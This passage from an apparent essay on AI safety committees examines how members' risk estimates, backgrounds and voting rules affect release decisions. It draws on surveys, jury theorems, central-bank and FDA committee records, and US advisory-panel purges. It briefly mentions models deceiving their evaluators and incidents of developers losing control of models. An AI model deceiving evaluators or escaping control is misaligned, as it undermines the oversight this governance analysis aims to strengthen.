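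Toxicologists in industry had somewhat more confidence than other toxicologists in animal tests as a guide to human health. But when a test was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, they tended to have less confidence than the others that the result applied to people. One would expect this pattern from people who want their employer's products to be safe, though there can also be good scientific reasons to doubt a particular cancer test, and people in industry may know more about how chemicals are used. An AI committee could guard against this bias by asking members, before they see the results of an evaluation, which results would make them refuse deployment.

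The questionnaire also nearly separated people's tolerance for risk from their beliefs about its size. It described a chemical that posed a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10 million, and 30 percent of the public did not agree that this was too small to worry about. Some may not have believed the figure, but others probably accepted it and still objected.

Scientists' views of risk also differ by discipline. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did, and were more opposed to imposing risks on people who had not consented to them. The groups therefore disagreed about which risks are acceptable as well as how great the risks are. Independently of field, university scientists saw more risk than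 those in private laboratories.

As with drug companies' advisers, the scientists' jobs may have changed their opinions, or they may have chosen jobs that suited opinions they already held. Either way, a panel of physicists from private laboratories would start out less worried about nuclear waste than a panel of university biologists.

### Estimates of AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary widely, partly because researchers ask different people about different events. The usual reference point is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that the median answer was a 5 percent chance of something like human extinction for three of the four wordings of the question, and 10 percent for the other. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean for one wording as 16.2 percent,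 which is well above either median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers.

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their May and June 2026 estimates of the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Specialists in AI safety give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a private summit on existential risk gave answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

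| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | The same | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent loss of power, before 2100 | 25% |
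| Audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, before it began | Extinction or severe, permanent loss of power, if AI advances unimpeded | In the 40–60% range |

The two middle rows come from the same expert panel, whose estimate rose fivefold when its members had to assume rapid progress. Two committee members with very different estimates may therefore agree about how dangerous an extremely capable system would be but disagree about how soon one will exist. Asking them about danger and timing separately would help. The panel also answered before the run of mathematical results that affected Christiano's view, so its members might give higher figures now.

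A person's estimate of risk does not by itself predict their vote, as a comparison of experts with the public shows. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent, and the public's median was 35 percent. But Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in an earlier round, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, against 42 percent of the public. The groups that thought a serious accident more likely were also more favourable to the technology. They presumably expect larger benefits, which raises the limit in the formula even if they dislike harm as much as the public does.

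The evidence on industry and academia is less clear than it was for toxicologists. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This resembles the pattern among toxicologists, but most people who do AI research in companies don't work at a frontier developer.

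In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including academics and researchers from frontier developers. The developers' researchers were more likely than the academics to take seriously the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and those who expressed little concern were mostly academics. The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and some of those interviewed came through the team's own network.

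A third source, *Introducing LEAP*, found almost no difference between professional groups. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The questions were not about catastrophe, and only 20 of the 76 industry panellists worked for one of five leading AI companies. Still, it seems unwise to assume that a member from industry will be calmer or more worried than one from a university. Whether someone specialises in AI safety looks like a much better guide to their view of risk.

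O'Donovan and colleagues also report that only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. They see this as a corrective to a debate that dwells on extreme scenarios. The figure shows that most researchers have other priorities, such as malicious use and misinformation, but not that 97 percent think catastrophe is very unlikely. A researcher who gave catastrophe a 5 percent chance might well name misinformation instead, because it is already happening.

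### What months of argument changed

In a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that their estimates were still far apart at the end. The median specialist gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

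*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project in 2023, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk worked together to find out why. Afterwards, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. A committee with a launch date in two weeks is unlikely to get closer to agreement than these volunteers did.

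By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6 percent.

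Across all the subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on the short-term questions did not share any particular view of the long-term risks. An appointing authority that tested candidates' forecasting would probably learn something about their judgement, but not whether to believe the candidate who puts the risk at 20 percent or the one who puts it at 0.12 percent.

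### Have companies chosen the comfortable?

Public statements by AI company staff don't fit well with critics' suspicion that the companies fill safety roles with people who aren't very worried. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of these statements. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Some researchers Field and colleagues spoke to thought that "deep believers" in rapid progress often leave universities for these companies.

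But high estimates of risk do not rule out the charge, because a company could choose people who also have a high tolerance for risk. A member might put the risk at 25 percent and still approve nearly every release because they think rivals would be more reckless. Employees who speak in public may also differ from committee members, most of whom are unnamed.

A company could largely settle whether less worried people are more likely to be chosen by anonymously surveying everyone senior enough to serve, asking how large they think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. Suppose 40 people were eligible and the five chosen all came from the less worried half. Random choice would produce that result only about 2 percent of the time, so it would be fairly strong evidence of selection. Finding that four or more of the five came from that half would be much weaker evidence, since it would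 happen by chance about 17 percent of the time. An outsider would need the same information from several companies before accusing the industry in general.

### Do safety bodies attract the alarmed?

The opposite charge is that people choose to work on AI safety because they are already frightened of AI. The gap between the safety leaders' 25 percent and the ordinary researchers' 5 percent fits this, and the 2026 survey's organisers warn that their respondents had probably already decided that the risks deserved attention. One commenter thought the people invited to the summit represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking on the subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which drew on 272 specialists, includes a similar warning about self-selected experts.

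These surveys cover a profession, though, and nobody has published comparable figures for the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart or the UN panel. The closest is an estimate by Geoffrey Irving, who led the UK institute's science in 2025. He has put the risk of human extinction at about 50 percent, without giving a date, but we can infer little from this about the views of the rest of the staff.

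Safety staff could also give high estimates of risk because of what they see at work. A tester who watches models deceive their evaluators has a reason to become more worried. To distinguish this effect from selection, an institute could record every applicant's estimate, including those of people it rejects or who decline an offer, and ask again after a year. If the people it hired were already far more worried than the other applicants, the institute was attracting or choosing worried people. If the two groups started out similar and the hires became more worried after seeing confidential results, people outside the institute should probably be more worried too.

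Showing that a member is far from the average opinion proves neither charge. The average depends on who answered and how the question was worded, and it can be badly wrong. In 2022, someone who gave AI a 40 percent chance of winning a mathematics gold medal by 2025 would have looked eccentric beside both groups in the tournament but been closer to the truth than either median. Most people with unusual opinions are not proved right in this way, so a committee has to examine the member's reasons.

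Henry Wallich disagreed with his colleagues more than almost anyone else in the Federal Reserve's history. US inflation passed 10 percent in the year he joined and again from 1979 to 1981. His childhood may explain why he worried about inflation more than they did, but it doesn't show that he was wrong.

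## How individual views become one decision

The same five people can approve a model under one voting rule and refuse it under another. Suppose they agree about the risk of a release but weigh its benefits and losses differently, so the highest risks they will accept are 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent. If a majority decides, a model with a risk of 3 percent passes because three members accept it, but one with a risk of 4 percent fails because only two do. The member with the 3 percent limit is therefore decisive, and replacing someone else may or may not change which member is decisive.

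| Change | Members' limits | Highest risk a majority accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 1, 3, 5, 10% | 3% |
| A second member at 0.5% replaces the one at 10% | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 3, 5% | 1% |
| A member at 0.1% replaces the one at 0.5% | 0.1, 1, 3, 5, 10% | 3% |

The member at 0.1 percent has the most extreme view in the table but makes no difference, because the person who left would also have voted against any model risky enough to divide the committee. Differences in risk estimates work similarly. Someone who thinks every risk is twice as high as colleagues do will vote like a member with half the limit.

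The effect of adding a member is harder to predict than the effect of replacing one, because a committee with an even number of members can tie. Suppose a safety committee has four members, with limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent, and a fifth joins with a limit of 0.5 percent. If a release needs majority approval, it takes three votes both before and after the newcomer joins. The newcomer will rarely vote for release, so the committee's limit stays at 3 percent. But if releases go ahead unless a majority votes for delay, the newcomer makes it easier to reach the three votes needed for delay, and the limit falls from 5 to 3 percent.

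OpenAI's releases don't need approval from its Safety and Security Committee, so it seems the committee would have to vote to delay one. If it decides by majority, Paul Christiano's arrival, probably as its fifth member, could have made it noticeably stricter.

### When a group judges better than its members

Members may instead accept the same risk and disagree about the facts. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a vote can then be more accurate than any of the voters. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right, so unlike the theorem about diverse problem solvers it fits a simple vote for or against release. It assumes that each member has the same chance *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that members make their mistakes independently. For an odd number of members *n*, the chance that the majority is right is:

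*the sum, over every k greater than n/2, of C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

If five members judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, exactly three of them are right in 31 percent of cases, four in 36 percent and all five in 17 percent. The majority is therefore right 84 percent of the time. With fifteen members it is right 95 percent of the time, and this approaches certainty as the group grows. When members are wrong more often than right, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member. If five members are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time.

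Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose that half the time all five members follow one shared signal, such as a staff briefing, that is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is then right about 77 percent of the time. Fifteen members would raise this only to about 82 percent, and no number of members could raise it above 85 percent, because extra votes cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares.

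Members of an AI company's safety committee often have similar training, work for the same employer and see the same test results, prepared by the company's own staff. A second team that tests the model separately may therefore improve the committee's judgement more than several new members would.

### How many votes a release should need

A committee that requires more than a simple majority to approve a release will approve fewer unsafe models, but it will also refuse more safe ones. The table is again based on five independent members, each right 70 percent of the time whether the model is safe or unsafe.

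| Votes needed to approve | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 53% |
| 5 of 5, so any member can block | 0.2% | 17% |

The best voting rule depends on how common unsafe models are and how much harm they do. If one model in ten is unsafe, a majority vote gives the best average result when the loss from an unsafe release is less than 21 times the benefit of a safe one. Between 21 and about 114 times, requiring four votes is better, and above that any member should be able to block a release. Above about 620 times, the company should release nothing, because the members' judgements are too uncertain to justify the risk. Two members who put the loss at 19 and 99 times the benefit would therefore disagree about the voting rule as well as about particular models.

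These figures assume that members vote according to their own evidence. In 1998 Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that jurors have a reason to vote differently when the verdict must be unanimous. If all five members of a committee must approve a release, one member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four have approved. Suppose safe and unsafe models are equally common, and one member's evidence suggests a model is unsafe. On that evidence alone, the model has a 30 percent chance of being safe. If the other four have each seen evidence that it is safe, the chance is 93 percent. The doubtful member can reasonably conclude that the doubt is probably mistaken whenever the vote matters.

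If everyone reasons this way, the power to block protects much less. When members regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, the equilibrium of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, where nobody gains by voting differently, has a member with unfavourable evidence still approving about 58 percent of the time. The committee then approves 18 percent of unsafe AI models, slightly more than under majority voting, and still refuses about half of the safe ones.

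If members were more cautious and all wanted to be 90 percent sure that a model was safe, they would go against their own evidence only about 5 percent of the time, and the committee would approve about 0.4 percent of unsafe models. Discussion also weakens the argument, because members who have already shared their evidence don't need to guess what their colleagues know. Even so, a company that gives every member a veto should tell them to vote on their own assessment and not assume that everyone else has checked.

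### The rules that AI bodies have published

The EU's scientific panel has the clearest published voting rule of any AI body. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members before it can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a dangerous model. Requesting information from a developer requires the support of only one third. The panel has had its full 60 members since June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so an alert takes 31 votes and an information request takes 20.

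It makes sense that asking a question needs the support of fewer members than issuing an alert. But because the required support is a share of all members, not only of those who vote, an expert's absence has the same effect as a vote against an alert. If 45 members took part, an alert would need the support of 69 percent of them. This could matter when the panel has to act quickly. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models, the European Commission reports. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act.

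OpenAI has not published a voting rule for its Safety Advisory Group or its Safety and Security Committee, and none is known for other developers' internal committees or the White House task force. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. By default, Delaware law requires a majority of a board's or committee's members to be present and lets a majority of those present decide. Two members of a five-person committee could therefore make a decision if only three attended, unless the company's own rules differ. A company should require at least a majority of all members for a decision about a dangerous model.

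### Internal and external members at the Bank of England

Researchers can test some of this theory on the votes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?* (Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera, 2014) covers 142 meetings from June 1997 to March 2009. At least one member dissented at 64 percent of them.

In their model, one of two interest rates is right for the economy, but nobody can observe which. Each member combines public information with a private assessment that contains some random error, then votes for the higher rate if sufficiently convinced that it is right. Two numbers describe a group of members. The first, σ, is the size of the error, so a lower σ means a more precise assessment. The second, θ, is the weight that members put on wrongly choosing the lower rate, and it is 0.5 for someone who thinks both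 mistakes are equally bad. Votes help to distinguish σ from θ because members with a high θ vote for the higher rate more often whichever rate is right, while members with a low σ do so more often only when the higher rate is right.

| | Internal members | External members |
|---|---|---|
| Error in private assessments, σ | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Weight on wrongly choosing the lower rate, θ | 0.65 | 0.34 |
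| θ if members vote strategically | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Internal members, who are executives of the Bank, made more precise assessments and favoured higher rates. At the most uncertain meetings, one internal member would choose correctly about 90 percent of the time. A committee of five would be right about nine percentage points more often, but going from five members to nine would add only one to three points. Less expert groups gain more from adding members. Matching five internal members would take an estimated 30 or so non-experts, each right about 69 percent of the time by the model's formula.

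Hansen and colleagues found no overall benefit from balancing the internal members' preference for higher rates with the external members' preference for lower ones. The external members' preference helped when public information pointed towards the higher rate and hurt when it pointed towards the lower one, and the effects roughly cancelled out.

This seriously challenges the idea that a company can improve a safety committee just by adding outsiders, but the estimates depend on some strong assumptions. The difference in preferences almost disappears if members vote strategically, considering only cases where their vote would be decisive, as in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's argument (last row of the table). Ordinary voting predicted the committee's behaviour better, but only by about one to three percentage points.

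The model also assumes that members' errors are independent. If internal members voted alike because they shared an employer or a forecast, its estimates of their accuracy would probably be too high. Tony Yates, who worked at the Bank for two decades, told the New Statesman that the internal members "act like a block vote". They hold five of the nine seats, so if they always voted together, whoever settled the block's position would decide the interest rate.

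Another result applies more easily to AI. Members who had worked in central banking before joining the committee favoured higher rates than those who had not, and this gap was wider than the one between internal and external members. Members' earlier careers therefore seem to explain their preferences better than their current posts do, although only one external member had been a central banker. A safety committee may gain less variety of opinion than it expects from an outsider who has spent years at another AI developer.

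Differences between members' assessments also persisted after long discussions. Hansen and colleagues conclude that giving everyone a vote has advantages over having one person decide with advisers' help. This counts against OpenAI's arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group only advises.

### Who dissents

Kristin Forbes, an external member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, examined its record of dissent in *Failure to launch*, a speech she gave shortly before leaving in 2017. From 1998 to 2013, about 10 percent of votes were dissents, and internal members cast 34 percent of those dissents. If every seat was filled, internal members dissented in about 6 percent of their votes and external members in about 15 percent.

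From 2014 until the speech, only 3 percent of votes were dissents, and internal members cast none of the 26. Forbes pointed out that the numbers were small and that a lot had changed around 2013, including the governor, several other members and the committee's instructions from the government. Some internal members had also joined a new committee on financial stability. Forbes thought that people with so many duties had less time for their own analysis, which would make it harder for them to challenge the staff's analysis. The share of internal members' speeches that discussed monetary policy fell from about 70 to 55 percent, while the share for external members stayed at 98 percent.

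The Bank of England's internal members voted unanimously until June 2018, when its chief economist, Andy Haldane, voted for an immediate rise in rates. Robinson and Satchi report in *Haldane Joins BOE MPC Dissent; New QE Guidance* that it was his first dissent.

Career incentives may also explain the gap between the two groups. In *The Dissent Voting Behaviour of Bank of England MPC Members*, Spencer found that external members were significantly more likely to dissent in the committee's early years. When they dissented, they usually wanted lower rates, while internal dissenters more often wanted higher ones. Spencer suggests that internal members have more reason to get along because they may work together long after leaving the committee. They may also want to look tough on inflation, as proper central bankers are expected to be. Employees on an AI company's safety committee face stronger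 pressure to get along, because the executives whose launch they oppose may decide their next promotion.

### How colleagues change a vote

A member who is always outvoted may still influence how the majority votes. American appeals courts are good evidence of this because they usually assign judges to panels of three roughly at random. Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Lisa Michelle Ellman studied thousands of these judges' votes in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004). In many areas of law, judges appointed by Republican presidents voted more conservatively when they sat with two other Republican appointees than with two Democratic ones. Democratic appointees voted more liberally when they sat with one another.

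A judge outnumbered two to one may persuade the other two, or make them more careful by threatening to expose a weak argument in a dissent. The outnumbered judge may also give in because writing a dissent takes work. Sunstein and colleagues found no such influence in abortion and death penalty cases, where judges presumably had firmer convictions. One cautious member could therefore make an AI committee stricter without holding the deciding vote, but probably not if the others have already made up their minds about catastrophic risk.

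Members of the FDA's drug advisory committees used to vote aloud in the order of their seats, so later voters heard the earlier votes. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker later withdrew because of heart risks, the chair called first on a Dr. Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." In 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, normally by electronic device.

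Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to study 10,466 votes on 813 questions. Votes were unanimous on 48 percent of questions under the old system and 29 percent under the new one. Because the questions might also have changed, they built a model in which some members rely only on their own assessment and others also consider the votes they have just heard. They estimated that about half of the members considered earlier votes, and that about 9 percent of votes under the old system would have gone the other way if the member had ignored earlier votes. In a simulation of questions that could equally well go either way, herding of this size raised the share of unanimous votes from 9 to 25 percent.

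Temporary members were more likely to be influenced than regular members (55 percent versus 38 percent). An AI company that invites a specialist to a single meeting should therefore probably not ask that person to vote after the regular members.

The change in voting may also have improved the discussion. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016, measured how varied the words in each transcript were. Discussions covered a wider range of topics after the change, and this accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimous votes. Members also shared speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another, probably because people who have to vote without knowing how their colleagues voted need to use the discussion to find out what those colleagues know.

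The committees' recommendations may also have become more accurate. For safety or efficacy reasons, companies withdrew or discontinued 6 of the 70 approved drugs that committees had recommended before the change, and 5 of the 145 recommended after it. Among drugs that did not initially carry the FDA's most serious type of warning, 14 of 43 from before the change later received one, compared with 6 of 68 from after it. But the newer drugs had been on sale for less time. An analysis that allowed for this still found fewer new warnings, but no statistically significant fall in withdrawals. The FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, and all the committees switched together, so there was no comparison group.

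Copying also makes a unanimous vote less informative. Suppose again that safe and unsafe models are equally common and that each of five members is right 70 percent of the time. If they judge independently, a unanimous vote for release means the model is almost 99 percent likely to be safe. If they all follow one shared signal half the time, the figure is only 74 percent. A four-to-one vote for release would then be much better evidence, making the model 93 percent likely to be safe, because a member can dissent only when they are not all following the same signal. Real committees don't fit these assumptions exactly, but a chief executive should not find a long run of unanimous recommendations very reassuring.

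### The chair, secret first votes and written dissents

A chair can affect the outcome without casting a vote, by choosing what the members vote on. At the Bank of England, the governor proposes an interest rate that seems likely to win a majority, and the other members then agree or dissent. A safety committee's chair can also look for a proposal that most members would accept. If the five members' limits on acceptable risk are 0.5, 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent and a model's risk is 4 percent, a proposal to release it fails by three votes to two. If another month of work would cut the risk to 3 percent, a proposal to release it after that work would pass by three votes to two. A chair who offers only a choice between release and refusal may never learn that a majority would accept the later release.

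Speaking order may also matter. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined divided votes on an FDA panel for heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even at meetings where everyone voted at once. Simple herding does not easily explain this, because it should make late speakers more likely to agree. Perhaps early speakers framed the debate and won over undecided members. Whatever the reason, a committee can easily change the speaking order between meetings and have a senior chair speak last.

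The chair also influences when discussion ends. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) models how FDA committees learn from questioning companies and agency staff. It estimates that the committees normally stop only when nearly all members are ready, so a majority cannot easily silence a dissenter. Cutting the time for discussion would generally make recommendations much less accurate. An AI committee could protect dissenters in the same way by letting any two members extend a discussion, with a limit on how often they can do so.

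Chairs of FDA device panels vote only to break ties, which happened once in the 49 meetings that Maisel-Campbell and colleagues studied. This lets the chair concentrate on running a fair discussion. But on a committee of five, it would leave four regular voters and make ties more common, so the rule may suit larger bodies better.

Before discussion, each member could privately write down a risk estimate and the highest risk they would accept. The secretary could then show everyone the figures without names. This would record what members thought before they influenced one another, and show whether they disagree about how large the risk is or how much risk to accept. The evidence for this step is indirect, because the FDA's experience supports simultaneous final votes rather than secret first ones. Writing down a number may make people reluctant to change it, and on a small committee colleagues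 will often guess whose it is. The chair could help by describing the figures as provisional and asking for new ones before the final vote.

Members who disagree with the result of the vote should be able to attach their reasons to the recommendation. If the five members in the earlier example judge independently, a vote of three to two for release implies only a 70 percent chance that the model is safe. An executive who hears only that the group recommends release cannot tell a split vote from a unanimous one. A written dissent also identifies the test or safeguard the member doubts, so staff can check it before launch.

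Publishing dissents immediately could reveal security weaknesses or make members write for an outside audience. A company could send them to the board and the outside auditor immediately, then publish them later with the dangerous details removed. Publication may not be enough to make employees speak up, since the Bank of England published every member's vote in the years when its internal members never dissented. To get honest dissents from staff, the company could have someone other than the executives responsible for the launch decide those employees' pay and promotion.

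## When new members change the decision, and when they do not

A committee's membership seldom changes while everything else stays the same. New studies may come out at about the same time, or the official who replaces the members may already have settled on a policy. Two US advisory committees, one on air quality and one on vaccines, still allow a fairly good comparison, because nearly all their members changed while the scientific evidence changed little.

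### The air-quality committee

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has seven members. That is too few to cover every relevant field, so the agency usually appointed a larger panel of specialists to help the committee with each pollutant. One of these pollutants is fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and can reach deep into the lungs. In 2012 the EPA set the limit for their average annual concentration at 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

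In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. He argued that scientists could not give independent advice to an agency that funded them. The rule exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received grants, and it did not exclude industry consultants. It mainly affected academics, many of whom study air pollution with EPA money.

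A year later Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, dismissed the particle panel and named five new members to the committee itself. Tony Cox, a risk consultant who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute, already chaired it, and most of the other members now came from state or local agencies. In April 2019 the committee told Wheeler that it lacked some of the expertise it needed, and asked him to reinstate the old panel or appoint a similar one. Wheeler instead gave it a pool of consultants who answered written questions.

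That October, twenty scientists from the dismissed panel met on their own with help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They and the official committee reviewed the same draft assessment by EPA staff and came to opposite conclusions.

| Who advised or decided | Annual limit, in micrograms per cubic metre |
|---|---|
| EPA staff, draft of 2019 | Evidence calls 12 into question |
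| Dismissed experts, October 2019 | 8 to 10 |
| Official committee, December 2019 | Most members: keep 12 |
| Wheeler, December 2020 | Kept 12 |
| Rebuilt committee, March 2022 | Majority: 8 to 10; minority: 10 to 11 |
| EPA under the next administration, February 2024 | 9 |

The two groups of 2019 disagreed largely about what counts as proof. Cox wanted stronger evidence that lower pollution would cause fewer deaths. The dismissed experts gave more weight to the many studies that had found higher death rates in more polluted places, even where the air already met the limit. Two committees rarely judge the same document within a few months, and the difference in their advice is good evidence that membership mattered. But the groups also differed in size and range of expertise, and the dismissed scientists had volunteered for the work and had some reason to resent the agency.

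In February 2020, a judge in New York found that the EPA had not properly explained Pruitt's grant rule, and a federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in April. The rulings ended the rule but did not change the committee's membership before Wheeler made the decision on particles.

Michael Regan, who led the EPA under President Biden, dismissed the whole committee in March 2021. On 10 June the agency announced that it would reconsider the limit, and a week later Regan named seven new members. The chair was Lianne Sheppard, a biostatistician who had served on the dismissed panel and had joined a lawsuit against the grant rule. All seven agreed that the limit of 12 was too high. The EPA had reviewed newer studies by then, but the dismissed experts had recommended 8 to 10 without that review, so new evidence probably explains little of the change.

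Most members of the new committee also wanted to cut the single-day limit from 35 to between 25 and 30, but Regan kept it at 35.

The second Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025. That November the EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the annual limit of 9, a request that needed no vote from an advisory committee. The EPA argued that it had set the limit without the thorough review that the law requires.

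### The vaccine committee

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, named the first new members of the vaccine committee on 11 June 2025, two days after removing all 17 previous members. The federal judge Brian Murphy (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, lists further appointments in September 2025 and in January and February 2026.

Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that Kennedy emphasised evidence-based science and diverse expertise. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) describes a group that included critics of COVID-19 vaccine policy and people from outside the field. As of December 2025, only the children's infectious disease specialist Cody Meissner had served on the committee before, according to Fierce Pharma's *CDC's ACIP votes to change longstanding hepatitis B vaccine guidance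 for newborns*.

The new members changed the committee's position on several vaccines. "Individual decision" in the table means that patients or parents decide with a clinician, whereas a routine recommendation makes vaccination the default.

| Vaccine | Committee's position before June 2025 | Under the new members |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly flu vaccine | Everyone aged six months or older | No change |
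| Flu vaccine with thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury | Acceptable | Manufacturers should stop using thimerosal (June 2025) |
| COVID-19 | Everyone aged six months or older | Individual decision (September 2025) |
| Hepatitis B at birth | All healthy newborns | Individual decision if the mother tests negative (December 2025) |

The hepatitis B vote is the best evidence that membership mattered, because little new evidence had appeared. In September the new committee voted 11 to 1 to postpone the decision, citing gaps in the data. In December it voted 8 to 3 for the change, and suggested that babies who don't get the first dose at birth wait until they are at least two months old (CDC, *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants*, 2025). One of the new members, the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Joseph Hibbeln, objected that nobody had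 presented any science on the two-month minimum, although the committee had waited three months to discuss it (CIDRAP, *CDC advisers drop decades-old universal hepatitis B birth dose recommendation*). Three days before the vote, a University of Minnesota project had published a review of more than 400 studies and concluded that the birth dose was safe and effective (Science News, *A CDC panel has struck down universal newborn hepatitis B vaccination*).

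The COVID-19 vote is weaker evidence that new members changed the decision, because the old members might also have voted for some change, though probably a smaller one. The old committee had unanimously recommended the vaccine for nearly everyone in June 2024, but by April 2025 most of its COVID-19 working group favoured a narrower recommendation.

The flu vaccine is an exception. *Prevention and Control of Seasonal Influenza with Vaccines*, the official guidance for the 2025–26 season, still recommends a yearly dose for everyone aged six months or older who has no medical reason to avoid it. This recommendation remained even after every committee member was replaced, although the new members were much more sceptical of vaccines.

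Kennedy also made policy without the committee. On 27 May 2025, before removing any of its members, he ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director, acting on the advice of the heads of three other health agencies and without the committee, reduced the number of vaccines routinely recommended for all children from 17 to 11. This was a larger change than any the committee voted for.

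Murphy ruled on 16 March 2026, in a lawsuit by medical organisations, that the January schedule and the appointments were probably unlawful. The ruling suspended the schedule and the three contested votes, and blocked 13 of the new members from serving. Murphy concluded that the CDC could not change the schedule without involving the committee, because Congress had tied insurance coverage and several public programmes to the committee's recommendations. The appointments seemed to break the legal requirement for balanced membership, which courts have often declined to enforce. According to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), a government filing, Murphy examined each appointee's qualifications separately. The ruling came nine months after the removals, by which time the CDC had put all three votes into effect.

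The government appealed only against the block on the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeals court's chief judge said the order did not explain why blocking them was legally justified, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. The committee had not met since March.

In November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) gave examples of decisions awaiting the committee, including whether to offer an extra early measles vaccination during the current outbreak. Former CDC director Rochelle Walensky described the committee as unable to meet. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

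A committee that cannot meet also affects policy, and the effect depends on what happens without its vote. Existing vaccine recommendations stay in force, and new ones have to wait. If an AI company's committee had to approve every release, the company could release nothing while the committee had too few members for a valid vote. If the committee could only object to releases, the company could release any system during that time.

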